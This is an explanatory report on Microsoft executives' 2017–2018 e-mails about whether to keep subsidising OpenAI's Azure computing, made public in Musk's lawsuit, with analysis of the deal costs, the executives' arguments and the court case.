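# Microsoft's internal e-mails of 2017 and 2018 on whether to keep subsidising OpenAI

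## Where the e-mails come from and who wrote them

In January 2018 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked more than a dozen of his executives whether the company should keep selling computing power at a steep discount to OpenAI, the artificial intelligence laboratory that would later make ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted far more computing power than it could pay for, and Microsoft already expected to lose money on a discount it had granted in 2016. The executives' replies are part of an e-mail thread that began on 11 August 2017, when Nadella congratulated Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, and then continued within Microsoft. The thread became public in 2026 through a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another founder, had brought against OpenAI and Microsoft.

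In early 2018, Microsoft was deciding whether to keep OpenAI as a customer at a loss. The sums in the e-mails are small compared with what Microsoft later invested in OpenAI: $1 billion in 2019 and more than $12 billion in later rounds, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. Microsoft came to hold 27% of the company.

Microsoft faced that question as a cloud provider, a company that rents out the computers in its data centres. Its cloud business, Azure, was trying to catch Amazon Web Services (AWS), the market leader in 2018. OpenAI needed either company to supply time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train most AI systems. A cloud provider publishes a list price for its computing, before any discount. It can also grant credits, an allowance of computing that it gives away or sells below the normal price. The list price differs from the provider's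 own costs, so $50 million off the list price does not mean a $50 million loss. Microsoft's executives measured the financial damage by gross margin, which is revenue minus the direct cost of supplying what the company sells. Gross margin is negative when a sale loses money.

The e-mails also refer repeatedly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people across most intellectual work. Even specialists use the term loosely. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a running list of trial exhibits, calls it "often vaguely defined". In the passages the press has quoted, the executives who doubted that OpenAI was near a breakthrough in AGI do not explain what they would have counted as one.

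### The laboratory and the executives

OpenAI was then a small nonprofit. According to The Verge's summary of its tax returns, it had 52 employees and about $13 million in revenue in 2016, and 99 employees and about $33 million in revenue in 2017, mostly from contributions and grants. Its articles of incorporation ruled out private gain. Nadella had taken an interest in its work training AI players of the video game Dota 2. OpenAI's program had just beaten a professional in a one-on-one match, and Altman wanted to move on to teams of five.

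Altman and Musk had been co-chairs since OpenAI's launch in December 2015, and Musk stayed on the board until February 2018. Relations had soured well before then. In August 2017 Musk told his money manager to keep withholding his usual quarterly donation of $5 million. In September, after a quarrel over who would control a planned for-profit company, he told his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. In January 2018 he wrote to them that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

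Nadella had the opposite impression and told his colleagues that same month that Musk was telling people OpenAI was on the verge of big breakthroughs. The published e-mails contain no sign that anyone at Microsoft knew how poorly Musk privately rated OpenAI's chances.

The press has quoted six people on the Microsoft side. Several accounts give job titles from later years, not the ones held when the e-mails were written.

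Nadella had run Microsoft since 2014. Kevin Scott, whose lines have been the most widely quoted, was fairly new. Microsoft hired him from LinkedIn as chief technology officer in January 2017, according to its archive of press coverage, and by that December its blog also listed him as an executive vice president. Harry Shum led the company's own AI research, and of the six, his job was the closest to OpenAI's work. A blog post he wrote with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, on 17 January 2018, a week after Nadella's question, gives his title as Executive Vice President of Microsoft AI and Research Group.

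Eric Horvitz directed the laboratories of Microsoft Research at the time of the thread. GeekWire calls him Microsoft's chief scientist, but he became chief scientific officer only in 2020. Jason Zander was "Azure chief at the time", according to Warren (2026) in *Microsoft was worried OpenAI would run off to Amazon and ‘shit-talk’ Azure*, a report for The Verge. Microsoft's blog archive gives his title on a post from 3 January 2018 as Executive Vice President, Strategic Missions and Technologies, but this looks like a later job that the site has attached to his old posts.

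Brett Tanzer's position at the time is the hardest to establish. Warren describes him as "now" vice president of Azure solutions and ecosystem. Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure* relays Warren's report but omits the "now", so a reader would think Tanzer held that title in 2018. GeekWire identifies him only as a Microsoft executive. His role in the thread is clearer, since he conveyed Microsoft's doubts to Altman and brought back Altman's counter-offers. Several accounts also call Altman OpenAI's chief executive, a position he took up after these e-mails.

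According to PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*, Nadella first took Altman's request to Tanzer, Zander, Horvitz and a colleague named Jason Graefe. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* reports that by January the thread also included Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, and at least one executive who was on holiday with his family in Antarctica. So the six people usually quoted are at most half of those Nadella consulted, and the others' absence from press accounts is little evidence of what they thought.

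### Musk's suit and the claim against Microsoft

Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* dates the case to 5 August 2024. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, a co-founder who is now its president, and also named Microsoft as a defendant. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), Musk argues that he gave OpenAI $38 million on condition that its work be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. He says OpenAI broke its word when it took billions from Microsoft and made plans to operate as a for-profit business. The claims against OpenAI that went forward in January 2026 included fraud, breach of charitable trust (misusing money given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that fairly belongs to someone else). Musk asked for between $79 billion and $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Bloomberg's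 *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). He also asked for Altman and Brockman to be removed from their posts, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI called the suit baseless and part of a pattern of harassment.

The case against Microsoft had narrowed by the time it reached a jury. MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026) reported that on 15 January 2026 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, threw out the claims of unjust enrichment and tortious interference (wrongfully disrupting somebody else's contract or business relationship). The only claim she left was that Microsoft had aided and abetted OpenAI's breach of its duties to donors such as Musk.

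To win on aiding and abetting, a plaintiff has to show that the helper actually knew of the wrong and gave it substantial assistance. Microsoft's lawyers said there was no evidence of either. The claim therefore depended on what people at Microsoft had known about OpenAI, and when, which made their old e-mails relevant to the court. The thread addresses that only indirectly, since it is mostly about price and what Microsoft would get in return. A separate message from March 2018, in which Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors were aware of its commercial plans, addresses it much more directly.

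On 18 May 2026, the jury ruled in OpenAI's favour (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) because Musk had waited too long to bring his claims (The American Lawyer, *Litigators of the Week*, 2026).

### Two releases

The e-mails came out twice, in January and May 2026. On 16 January, the day after the judge sent the case to trial, a large batch of pretrial exhibits became public. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents and published its findings on 20 January. Much of what made headlines in May was already in that story, including Scott's worry that OpenAI would leave for Amazon, Shum's account of an unimpressive visit to the laboratory and Horvitz's suspicion about the motive for the Dota 2 work. The public copy had the sums blacked out, so readers learned that Zander thought the deal's cost made it "a non-starter", but not what the cost was.

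The trial opened on 27 April. Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers to make every admitted exhibit public by three in the afternoon each day and to confer about sealing Microsoft's proprietary documents (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Pretrial Order No. 1*, 2026). The figures still became public on Thursday 7 May, when the jury saw a version of the thread that included them. WIRED, The Verge, PC Gamer and Sherwood News all reported on it. Readers could now check the arithmetic as well as read the executives' tactless remarks, because the May version gave the price OpenAI had paid for an hour on a GPU, the loss Microsoft had projected on the 2016 deal and Zander's estimate of what the new deal would add.

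The document itself is hard to look up. The Verge, PC Gamer and Sherwood News give no exhibit number for it. The exhibit numbers run past 1,400, and The Verge's list of exhibits ends on 1 May, six days too early to include it. The two releases could also be confused. GeekWire treats the August 2017 exchange and the January 2018 debate as separate episodes, several paragraphs apart, while Sherwood News describes a single thread running from one to the other.

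### How far to trust the record

These working e-mails were written years before anyone had a lawsuit in mind, so they are better evidence of what the executives thought than anything the executives might say now. But GeekWire warned that the January exhibits were a partial record, chosen to support Musk's claims. Microsoft declined to comment, so it has not filled in the background publicly. A lawyer's selection probably distorts this thread less than the collection as a whole, because a chain of replies includes the disagreements, and this one contains a good deal that was of no obvious use to Musk.

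The larger problem is that most readers know the thread only through excerpts, and the excerpts are not exact. In the passage of Nadella's January message that Sherwood News printed, he remarks on Musk's breakthroughs, then says that OpenAI was also working on designs for NPUs, chips built specially for AI, and then says that OpenAI was pushing AI harder than anyone Microsoft worked with. PC Gamer leaves out the sentence about NPUs without marking the gap with an ellipsis. The cut is small, but it removes the only concrete piece of research that Nadella mentions there, which might have mattered to a company buying chips by the thousand.

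The accounts also differ on when Altman made his request. Warren puts it "just days" after the Dota 2 victory, while PC Gamer puts it "a few weeks later". Warren dates Zander's reply to August 2017, so the request cannot have come more than twenty days after the victory.

Other errors attribute e-mails to the wrong person. Sherwood News credits Horvitz with an e-mail that begins "My worst case scenario" and imagines OpenAI leaving Azure for AWS and then sharing some big innovation with Microsoft's competitors. PC Gamer, which quotes the message at greater length, names Zander as its author. Zander was the head of Azure, so the message expresses a salesman's fear of losing an account to the market leader. If Horvitz, the director of the research laboratories, had written it, it would have been a scientist's judgement that OpenAI might make an important discovery. Horvitz's actual contribution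 was about steering the Dota 2 work towards collaboration between people and machines.

The most quoted phrase in the thread, "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", is Scott's description of how OpenAI treated Microsoft. In the full sentence, which PC Gamer prints, he describes OpenAI as "treating us like" such a bucket, where "us" is Microsoft. He was complaining that OpenAI saw Azure as interchangeable hardware that any other cloud provider could replace. Readers sometimes mistake the phrase for his verdict on OpenAI.

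## What OpenAI asked for and what it would have cost

In January 2018, Microsoft executives worried about losing OpenAI to Amazon, which had been its cloud provider before Microsoft. OpenAI's launch announcement in December 2015 had listed Amazon Web Services as a donor, and Nadella noticed within hours. "Did we get called to participate?" he asked his team, in a message that GeekWire found among the court filings. He also wondered how open the laboratory could be if it was tied to Amazon's cloud.

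### The move from Amazon to Azure

According to a Microsoft slide deck from August 2016, OpenAI had committed $10 million to Amazon and received $50 million of computing in return. The contract was up for renewal that September. Microsoft's staff saw a chance to win a well-known customer just as Azure was launching its GPU service, and they hoped other developers and start-ups would follow. In late September, Altman told Musk that he had negotiated a $50 million "compute donation" from Microsoft, spread over three years. He said Amazon had become difficult about terms, "especially on marketing commits", and that its service "wasn't that good technically anyway".

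In 2016 Microsoft asked OpenAI for marketing commitments. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online transcription, includes the non-binding term sheet that Altman forwarded to Musk on 16 September. Microsoft offered computing worth $60 million at list price for $10 million over three years. If OpenAI used less than $10 million worth, it would owe the difference at the end. In return OpenAI would try out several Microsoft products, give feedback on them, and "evangelize" Azure to other researchers and developers as its preferred public cloud. Musk replied that reading this had made him feel nauseous. Altman said Microsoft had already agreed to drop that section. Four days later Musk's chief of staff, Sam Teller, reported that Microsoft would go ahead without requiring OpenAI to promote Azure and would let either side end the agreement at any time.

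Tanzer told his colleagues in the thread that OpenAI had agreed to pay $10 million for $60 million of computing. When Teller described the revised agreement as being "for a full $50m", he was probably giving the size of the discount, as Altman had done when he spoke of a donation. An earlier GeekWire story took Teller to mean that OpenAI would pay Microsoft $50 million. That is hard to reconcile with Tanzer's account, and a nonprofit with revenue of about $13 million in 2016 would have struggled to pay that much.

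Microsoft's price was only slightly lower than Amazon's. OpenAI had been paying Amazon 20 cents for each dollar of computing, and it would now pay Microsoft about 17. Winning OpenAI's business took a discount of about 80%, and Amazon had shown that it would grant one. That made the later fear that OpenAI would return to AWS more plausible, although Altman's complaints about Amazon suggested that he would not want to go back.

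Microsoft was to get mostly publicity for its money, but Musk's objections removed much of the obligation to provide it. In 2018 Scott complained that Microsoft had earned little marketing benefit from OpenAI, a result Musk had wanted.

On 15 November 2016, Brockman, Sutskever and Altman (2016) announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft* that Azure would be OpenAI's primary cloud for deep learning. They praised its hardware but did not mention the price. They also wrote that OpenAI would use "thousands to tens of thousands of these machines" in the coming months. By this report's calculation, 10,000 GPUs running continuously at the list price would use up a $60 million allowance in about seven months, but Microsoft had priced the deal to last three years.

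### What the 2016 deal cost Microsoft

According to PC Gamer, OpenAI paid $0.24 for each GPU-hour (one GPU running for one hour), 79% less than the list price of $1.15. That discount is slightly smaller than the 83% implied by a price of $10 million for $60 million of computing, possibly because the $60 million also covered computing other than GPUs.

Tanzer told his colleagues that Microsoft had projected a loss of $15 million over the three years of the deal. Adding the $10 million that OpenAI was to pay gives a cost to Microsoft of $25 million, or about 42% of the list price. This is the author's calculation, and it assumes that by "loss" Tanzer meant cost minus payment.

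The projection also depended on how quickly OpenAI used its allowance, and Tanzer reported that OpenAI would use all of it in half the time. Faster use could have made the same amount of computing more expensive for Microsoft, which might have had to buy machines sooner or give OpenAI machines it could have rented to someone else at a better price. The actual loss may therefore have been more than $15 million. The American Bazaar reported that Nadella told jurors in May 2026 that Microsoft had absorbed a $15 million loss on the discounted computing. Since that is exactly the sum in Tanzer's e-mail, Nadella may have been repeating the old projection, and his testimony is weak evidence of what Microsoft actually lost.

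The faster pace also helps to explain the timing of the later debate. At that pace, OpenAI's three-year allowance would have run out in March 2018, eighteen months after the signing date proposed in the term sheet. Little of it would have been left when Nadella wrote to his executives in January.

### The request for $300 million

OpenAI wanted more computing power because its researchers had changed their minds about how to use it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and one of its leading researchers, explained the change to Musk in an e-mail of June 2017 that OpenAI (2024) later published. A big cluster had once let a laboratory run more experiments, but it could not make any single experiment much faster. Now researchers could link hundreds of GPUs on one experiment, and Sutskever thought that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. The Dota 2 project already used more than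 a thousand processor cores for every experiment on the one-on-one game, and each experiment on the five-a-side game would have to be at least ten times larger. Sutskever wanted ten times as many GPUs within one or two months.

That same month Musk asked Nadella for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs, and told his OpenAI colleagues afterwards that there was "a good chance they will do it". In a later court filing, quoted in PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2?*, Musk's lawyers wrote that he had asked for more discounted computing and that "Nadella agreed". But according to GeekWire's description of Musk's own e-mail, Nadella had only said he would discuss the idea with his cloud team. PC Gamer also links the price of $0.24 an hour to Musk's call, but that price came from the previous year's deal.

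Altman made his request in August, in reply to Nadella's congratulations on the Dota 2 win. He proposed a joint team to take on the five-a-side game and predicted "major new breakthroughs in AI". He estimated that the work would need "probably something like $300M at Azure list prices" and said OpenAI could fund some of it, "but not that much", without naming a sum. Nadella forwarded the message to his colleagues, said they had "been on this road before", and asked how he should reply.

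The request was five times the 2016 allowance and about nine times OpenAI's 2017 revenue. At $1.15 an hour, $300 million buys about 261 million GPU-hours, enough to run roughly 30,000 GPUs for a year or 10,000 for three years. Musk had asked for 10,000 servers, but the match may be a coincidence, because one server often holds several GPUs and the newest chips would have cost more to rent. These calculations, and others in this section without a named source, are the author's own.

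Converting the whole sum into GPUs gives an idea of its size but is a poor guide to what OpenAI would have run, because the Dota 2 project relied heavily on ordinary processors to play the games from which the program learned. According to PC Gamer, OpenAI said in 2018 that it was training its five-a-side program on 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores.

List price also exaggerates what the computing was worth to OpenAI, which could buy its own machines. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that going from 600 GPUs to 5,000 would cost at most $12 million for equipment, plus $5 million to $6 million to run it over the next year. The equipment comes to about $2,700 per added GPU, enough to rent one from Azure for about a hundred days at list price, or almost 16 months at the discounted price of $0.24 an hour. The comparison is rough, since the chips Sutskever had in mind may have been cheaper than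 Azure's. Still, it suggests that OpenAI had little reason to rent at anything near list price, and that Microsoft could not expect it to become a full-price customer once the discount ended.

### Zander's test and the "non-starter"

Zander was at first inclined to find a way to support the project. He told Nadella that the public relations and marketing staff would not support it, because they had taken Nadella's earlier guidance to mean that Microsoft did not want to promote "machines beating humans". Zander thought they were being too literal, and he believed that attention from Altman and Musk would help Azure build momentum. He also saw a benefit in the size of the order, which would push Microsoft to add machines and let it buy from suppliers on a larger scale.

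He wanted to go ahead if the gross margin came out at zero or the loss was small enough to count as a marketing expense, but he wrote that he "won't take a complete bath to do it."

A few days later Zander had the analysis. He put the cost to Microsoft at about $150 million "over the current contract" and called the deal "a non-starter". Warren quotes him as saying that, to make sense, the deal would have to bring in at least $500 million of additional revenue that Microsoft could not get more efficiently in some other way. Since $150 million is 30% of $500 million, he may have been assuming that Azure earned a margin of about 30% on extra revenue. He gave no sign of thinking that the publicity could bring in that much. Tanzer later told Altman that the numbers were "huge even for Microsoft".

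Zander's phrase "over the current contract" could mean that Microsoft would lose $150 million on top of what it was already losing, or that it would lose $150 million during the remaining life of the 2016 deal. On either reading, Microsoft expected to lose about ten times as much as on the 2016 deal while supplying five times as much computing.

The August estimate of a $150 million loss is too high to fit the 2016 figures. In the earlier projection, computing apparently cost Microsoft 42% of list price. At that rate, computing with a list price of $300 million would have cost about $125 million, so Microsoft would have lost less than $150 million even if it had given it all away. To lose $150 million, Microsoft's cost must have been at least half of list price, or about two-thirds if OpenAI had again paid a sixth of list price, which would have been $50 million.

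OpenAI's request for newer chips could have raised the estimated loss, because Microsoft might have had to buy thousands of them for a single customer with no assurance that anyone would rent them afterwards. The analysts might also have counted the revenue Azure would lose by turning other customers away. The published e-mails do not include the analysis, so there is no way to tell which of these assumptions mattered, or whether less cautious ones would have made the loss small enough for Zander to treat as a marketing expense.

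According to GeekWire, Microsoft turned the request down, and OpenAI contracted with Google for the Dota 2 project instead. This makes it harder to read the e-mail thread as a contest between Microsoft and Amazon alone.

### The Xbox proposal

Several months after the August refusal, by Warren's account, Altman returned with a smaller proposal built around Xbox, Microsoft's video game business. OpenAI would make "an open offer to share their technology and IP", as Tanzer summarised it, and Microsoft would expand its sponsorship of the Dota 2 research. Altman hoped the two companies could speed up the use of reinforcement learning in Microsoft's games platform and so set it apart from its rivals. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error in pursuit of a reward, to train its Dota 2 players.

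This offer was better than the August one in at least one respect, because Altman was now offering access to the technology, although Tanzer's summary does not specify which technology or on what terms. In August Altman had proposed a joint team and promised breakthroughs, but in the published excerpts he had not said what Microsoft would own or be able to use.

OpenAI had also reduced its request to an additional $35 million to $50 million in Azure credits, at most a sixth of the August figure. If that sum was at list price and the 2016 cost ratio still held, supplying the credits would have cost Microsoft $15 million to $21 million. That is about what Microsoft had expected to lose on the 2016 deal, and far below the loss that had ruled out the August request.

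The Xbox team was interested in "exploring collaboration opportunities" but could not commit to the research costs alone. The published excerpts contain no further reason. One likely difficulty is that the whole expense would have come out of Xbox's budget, while much of any benefit, such as Azure's reputation among AI developers, would have gone to other parts of the company. Azure stood to gain that reputation but had already set a limit on what it would pay for it. By January 2018 Tanzer had told Altman that he was having trouble finding anyone inside Microsoft to sponsor a larger deal.

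## What the executives argued in January 2018

Tanzer likewise told Nadella and other senior executives that no team would sponsor a bigger deal. The discounts would end after March, about when OpenAI was on course to use up its 2016 allowance. He added that OpenAI's people "have been up in the area recently across the lake". GeekWire reads this as a reference to Amazon, whose headquarters are in Seattle, across Lake Washington from Microsoft's.

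On 10 January Nadella forwarded this to more than a dozen executives. He thought OpenAI was pushing AI harder than Microsoft's own teams or any of its other partners, and he passed on Musk's talk of coming AGI breakthroughs. But he could not tell what research OpenAI was doing, or how it would help Microsoft "get ahead" if OpenAI shared it. In a passage that PC Gamer prints, he wrote that Microsoft was "just renting/discounting HW" (hardware), with "no real learning/feedback cycle back to our work". A cloud provider can learn from a demanding customer, for example about how its chips and networks cope with very large training runs, but Nadella did not see Microsoft learning anything like this from OpenAI.

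The replies came that day and the next. Scott doubted both the breakthroughs and the return, though he worried about what OpenAI would say about Azure if Microsoft refused. Shum agreed with Scott, and with "Brett/Jason", that it made no financial sense to "keep doing this undifferentiated GPU deal". Tanzer and Zander had evidently opposed the existing terms by then. Zander then sent a follow-up that presented Scott's worry as much more serious. Horvitz described how he had tried to interest OpenAI in a different kind of project.

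In the published excerpts, nobody argues for simply giving OpenAI what it wanted. The executives differed over how much a refusal might cost Microsoft.

### Whether a breakthrough was near

Scott wrote that he was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI". Shum wrote that he had visited the laboratory about a year earlier and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough".

Shum was in a good position to say that OpenAI had not been close to AGI when he visited in early 2017, and nothing that happened over the following year proved him wrong. But Nadella was asking about 2018, and the visit could not have shown Shum much about that. In the post *OpenAI Five*, OpenAI (2018) dates its first Dota 2 program to March 2017, when it could beat the game's scripted opponents but "got confused against humans". The researchers then began randomly varying the characters' health, speed and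 other properties during training, which forced the program to try a wider range of strategies, and it started to beat people. By August it had beaten a professional. Shum's visit probably came before all of this, and before Sutskever argued in June 2017 that progress depended on running much larger experiments. OpenAI's staff had also nearly doubled since 2016.

Shum described two main lines of research, games such as Dota 2 and robots that learned from observation. At least some of what he knew about the Dota 2 work must have been less than a year old. He did not mention language. OpenAI published its first GPT model, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, in June 2018, and Nadella later testified that language models persuaded him and Scott to invest.

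The evidence for a breakthrough was weaker still. Nadella had it second-hand from Musk, who was telling his co-founders the opposite that same month. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla the previous June, wrote in a reply to Musk listed by The Verge that OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not reach the scale needed to compete seriously with Google. He was worried about money, which Microsoft could have helped with, not about the quality of the science.

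OpenAI's account of the Dota 2 work partly supports Scott and Shum. Many researchers, including OpenAI's, had thought that a program would need new methods to plan over a 45-minute game. In June 2018 OpenAI reported that existing methods could do it at sufficient scale, "without fundamental advances, contrary to our own expectations". So the "major new breakthroughs" that Altman had predicted to Nadella did not arrive, at least not as new ideas. But this also means Microsoft's executives were applying a poor test. They were looking for a scientific breakthrough, while OpenAI was getting its results by using far more computing, which it had asked Microsoft to supply.

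Scott later thought he had judged OpenAI too quickly. According to Windows Central, he told Nadella and Bill Gates in 2019 that he had been "highly dismissive" of OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, while they competed over "the most impressive game-playing stunt". If he already held this view in January 2018, his doubts about AGI came in good part from thinking that success at games was weak evidence of progress towards it.

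### What Microsoft would get in return

Whatever the forecast for AGI, Scott was also "not sure what Microsoft is going to get out of it", and he thought the company had earned little branding or marketing benefit so far. His complaint that OpenAI treated Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" was about bargaining power as well as pride. A customer that any cloud provider could serve can leave for a better price, so a discount keeps its business only while the discount lasts. OpenAI had already left Amazon for Azure when its discounted Amazon contract came up for renewal.

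The software OpenAI was using supports Scott's description. OpenAI trained its Dota 2 players on its own system, Rapid, and by June 2018 it had versions for Azure, Google's cloud and Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing software across many machines, whoever owns them. The one-on-one player had trained on 60,000 processor cores at Azure. Its five-a-side successor used 128,000 "pre-emptible" cores at Google, which are spare capacity that a provider sells cheaply and can take back at short notice. Since OpenAI could tolerate losing machines in the middle of a job, it had little need of a special relationship with its supplier.

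Microsoft was partly to blame for this. It had agreed in 2016 to drop OpenAI's promotional duties, and the published terms of that deal gave it no claim on OpenAI's research. Altman had since offered to share technology, and Nadella's phrase "if shared with us" suggests he remembered the offer. But the offer was useful only if a team at Microsoft wanted the technology, and Tanzer could not find such a team. Shum, who ran the division best placed to use it, sided with the sceptics.

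According to PC Gamer, Scott listed several "what-if" scenarios that might have changed his mind but thought none of them likely. PC Gamer does not print the list. Judging by his complaints, he would have wanted OpenAI either to depend on something that only Azure could provide or to hand over technology that Microsoft could use. The 2019 deal largely met both conditions by giving Microsoft exclusive cloud rights and a commercial licence.

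### What Amazon might gain

Scott and Zander had different worries about OpenAI leaving for Amazon, though press accounts tend to combine them. Scott's was about publicity. In a passage that Windows Central prints at length, he wrote that OpenAI was gaining credibility among AI researchers, was "recruiting well", and was likely to become "an influential voice". He would have loved it to be a "net promoter" of Microsoft and Azure, a marketing term for a customer who recommends a company to others, but he was "not sure that alone is worth what they're asking". An angry OpenAI might put some developers off Azure, but Scott could roughly estimate the value of avoiding that harm, and he thought it was probably less than the price.

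Zander's "worst case scenario" began with the same insults, after which OpenAI would move to AWS and "land with some big new innovation" that it shared with Microsoft's competitors. He wrote that before walking away altogether, Microsoft would have to be convinced that OpenAI would not produce any "unique / valuable IP" (intellectual property) that would give its cloud partner an advantage. Sherwood News originally attributed this message to Horvitz but has since corrected the error.

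Zander was arguing for keeping an option open. In finance, the buyer of an option pays a small sum now for the chance to benefit later, and the option can be worth buying even if it will probably never pay off. Suppose that continuing to support OpenAI would have cost Microsoft $20 million, roughly the upper end of what the January request might have cost to supply, and that a major discovery by OpenAI would be worth $500 million to whichever cloud company had the partnership. A 4% chance of such a discovery would then justify the expense, because 4% of $500 million is $20 million. If the discovery were worth $5 billion, a 0.4% chance would be enough.

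These sums are invented, but they show why Scott's and Shum's doubts did not answer Zander's concern. Someone who was 95% sure that OpenAI would discover nothing important could still have favoured paying. The innovation that worried Zander could fall short of AGI and could be years away. To answer him, the sceptics would have had to argue that the chance of such an innovation was tiny even over many years, or that it would be worth little.

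A better reply to Zander would have been that more credits would not have bought Microsoft much of an option. Under the 2016 deal either side could leave at any time. More credits on similar terms would have earned some goodwill, but OpenAI could have taken them, made its discovery and gone to Amazon anyway. If paying had raised Microsoft's chance of sharing in a discovery by only 20 percentage points, the $500 million discovery would have needed a 20% chance of happening, rather than 4%, to justify the same $20 million. Zander's argument therefore supported negotiating a different contract more strongly than it supported extending the old one.

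His test is also very hard to fail, because nobody can be sure that a talented laboratory will never invent anything valuable. The same reasoning would have had Microsoft subsidising a great many start-ups. In August 2017 Zander had put the burden of proof on those who favoured a deal, when he wanted the larger one to bring in at least $500 million of extra revenue. He may have relaxed this standard because the later request was smaller. A refusal would not have been final either, since Microsoft could come back later and pay more, as it did.

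The executives had little evidence that OpenAI would move to Amazon. Tanzer had evidence of a trip to Seattle but not of an offer, and Google also had engineers there. Altman had complained about Amazon's terms and technology when he left in 2016. Yet Amazon is the only destination the executives name in the published passages.

### What the research was for

Horvitz focused more on the purpose of the work than on its price. He had talked to Brockman on Skype and proposed a collaboration on "extending human intellect with AI" rather than beating people, and he thought OpenAI could direct some of its research towards this, "even in Dota". The call was friendly, but he did not sense much interest. He still favoured working together, but without millions of dollars in support.

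He suspected that the Dota 2 work came from "a need to show how AI can crush humans", which would help Musk persuade people to worry about AI. Shum instead thought that Altman was "all about gaming and beating human champions", perhaps because of DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program had beaten a world champion at the board game Go in 2016.

Horvitz's theory does not fit well with what happened next, since Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and the Dota 2 project continued for more than a year without him. OpenAI said publicly that it chose complex video games because they have some of the messiness of the real world, so a system that mastered them might be useful elsewhere. Any laboratory would say something similar, but OpenAI's other work gave the claim some support. OpenAI used Rapid on other problems, and its robotics team was applying similar randomisation to physical robots while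 the Dota 2 team was using it in the game. Shum's two lines of research had more in common than his description suggests. His guess about rivalry with DeepMind is harder to rule out, but a wish to beat DeepMind is compatible with a serious research programme.

Horvitz also overstated the contrast between beating people and helping them. Dozens of professional players trained against the one-on-one program in the months after its victory. A Dota 2 commentator known as Blitz told OpenAI that the program had changed how people thought about one-on-one play.

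Still, Horvitz had identified a commercial problem. Microsoft's publicity staff did not want to promote machines beating humans, and the aim of the Dota 2 matches was to beat humans. Scott complained that OpenAI had brought Microsoft little marketing benefit, but Microsoft would have been reluctant to advertise a bigger victory at Dota 2. The kind of project Horvitz proposed would have suited the company much better, but OpenAI did not seem to want it, and Microsoft was not offering much money to persuade it.

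### The refusal and the move to Google

Microsoft declined to expand the deal, and OpenAI took the Dota 2 work to Google. The move most likely came in the first half of 2018, since Altman was still seeking Microsoft's sponsorship for the research some months after August 2017. GeekWire reports the move straight after the e-mails of that August, which could suggest that it preceded the January debate. The technical record shows only that the work was at Google by June 2018. The *OpenAI Five* post, dated 25 June, describes the system as it stood on 6 June, running on Google's cloud. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018), also published on 25 June, reported that the bots ran on Google Cloud, using Nvidia P100 GPUs.

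The final version began training a few days later, on 30 June 2018, and the run lasted until 22 April 2019. The training system ran on Google Cloud Platform, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019). On 13 April 2019 the program beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although human players abandoned many of those games.

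The run needed far less hardware than Altman's first request implied. At the peak, 1,536 GPUs were updating the program, while a separate group of GPUs chose its moves in the practice games. Running 3,000 GPUs nonstop for the whole period would have cost about $25 million at $1.15 an hour, the price Azure had listed for its older chips. The full bill would have been higher, because this estimate leaves out the ordinary processors and all the earlier experiments. But it is much closer to the $35 million to $50 million in credits that OpenAI wanted by January than to the $300 million Altman had mentioned in August, so the request Microsoft's executives were turning down was fairly realistic.

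Neither of the fears about Amazon came true in the Dota 2 work. The *OpenAI Five* post contains no criticism of Azure. The winning program used what Berner and colleagues call "existing reinforcement learning techniques" at a much larger scale, and they published their methods. Google supplied the machines but gained no obvious technical advantage over Microsoft by doing so.

Google did gain a large customer. The Information's *Microsoft, AWS, Others Boast of ‘Exclusive’ Cloud Customers Who Aren’t*, citing two people with direct knowledge, reported that OpenAI had been among Google Cloud's ten biggest commercial customers since at least 2018. OpenAI's founders regarded Google as their most dangerous rival in AI but still rented its computers, which strongly supports Scott's remark about "undifferentiated GPUs". OpenAI was still spending tens of millions of dollars a year on Google Cloud after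 July 2019, when it announced that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider.

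## How the e-mails have been used in court and in the press

The executives in the thread were arguing about whether OpenAI was worth the money, but the claim against Microsoft that went to trial depended on what they knew about OpenAI's duties to its donors.

### What Musk had to prove

Gonzalez Rogers explained the legal test in her ruling of 15 January 2026, which FindLaw published online as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Musk had to prove that Microsoft actually knew of the specific wrong and substantially helped with it. Microsoft contested only the knowledge at that stage. A hunch "that something fishy was going on", in the words of an earlier case she quoted, is not enough, but a plaintiff can rely on circumstantial evidence that the defendant must have known.

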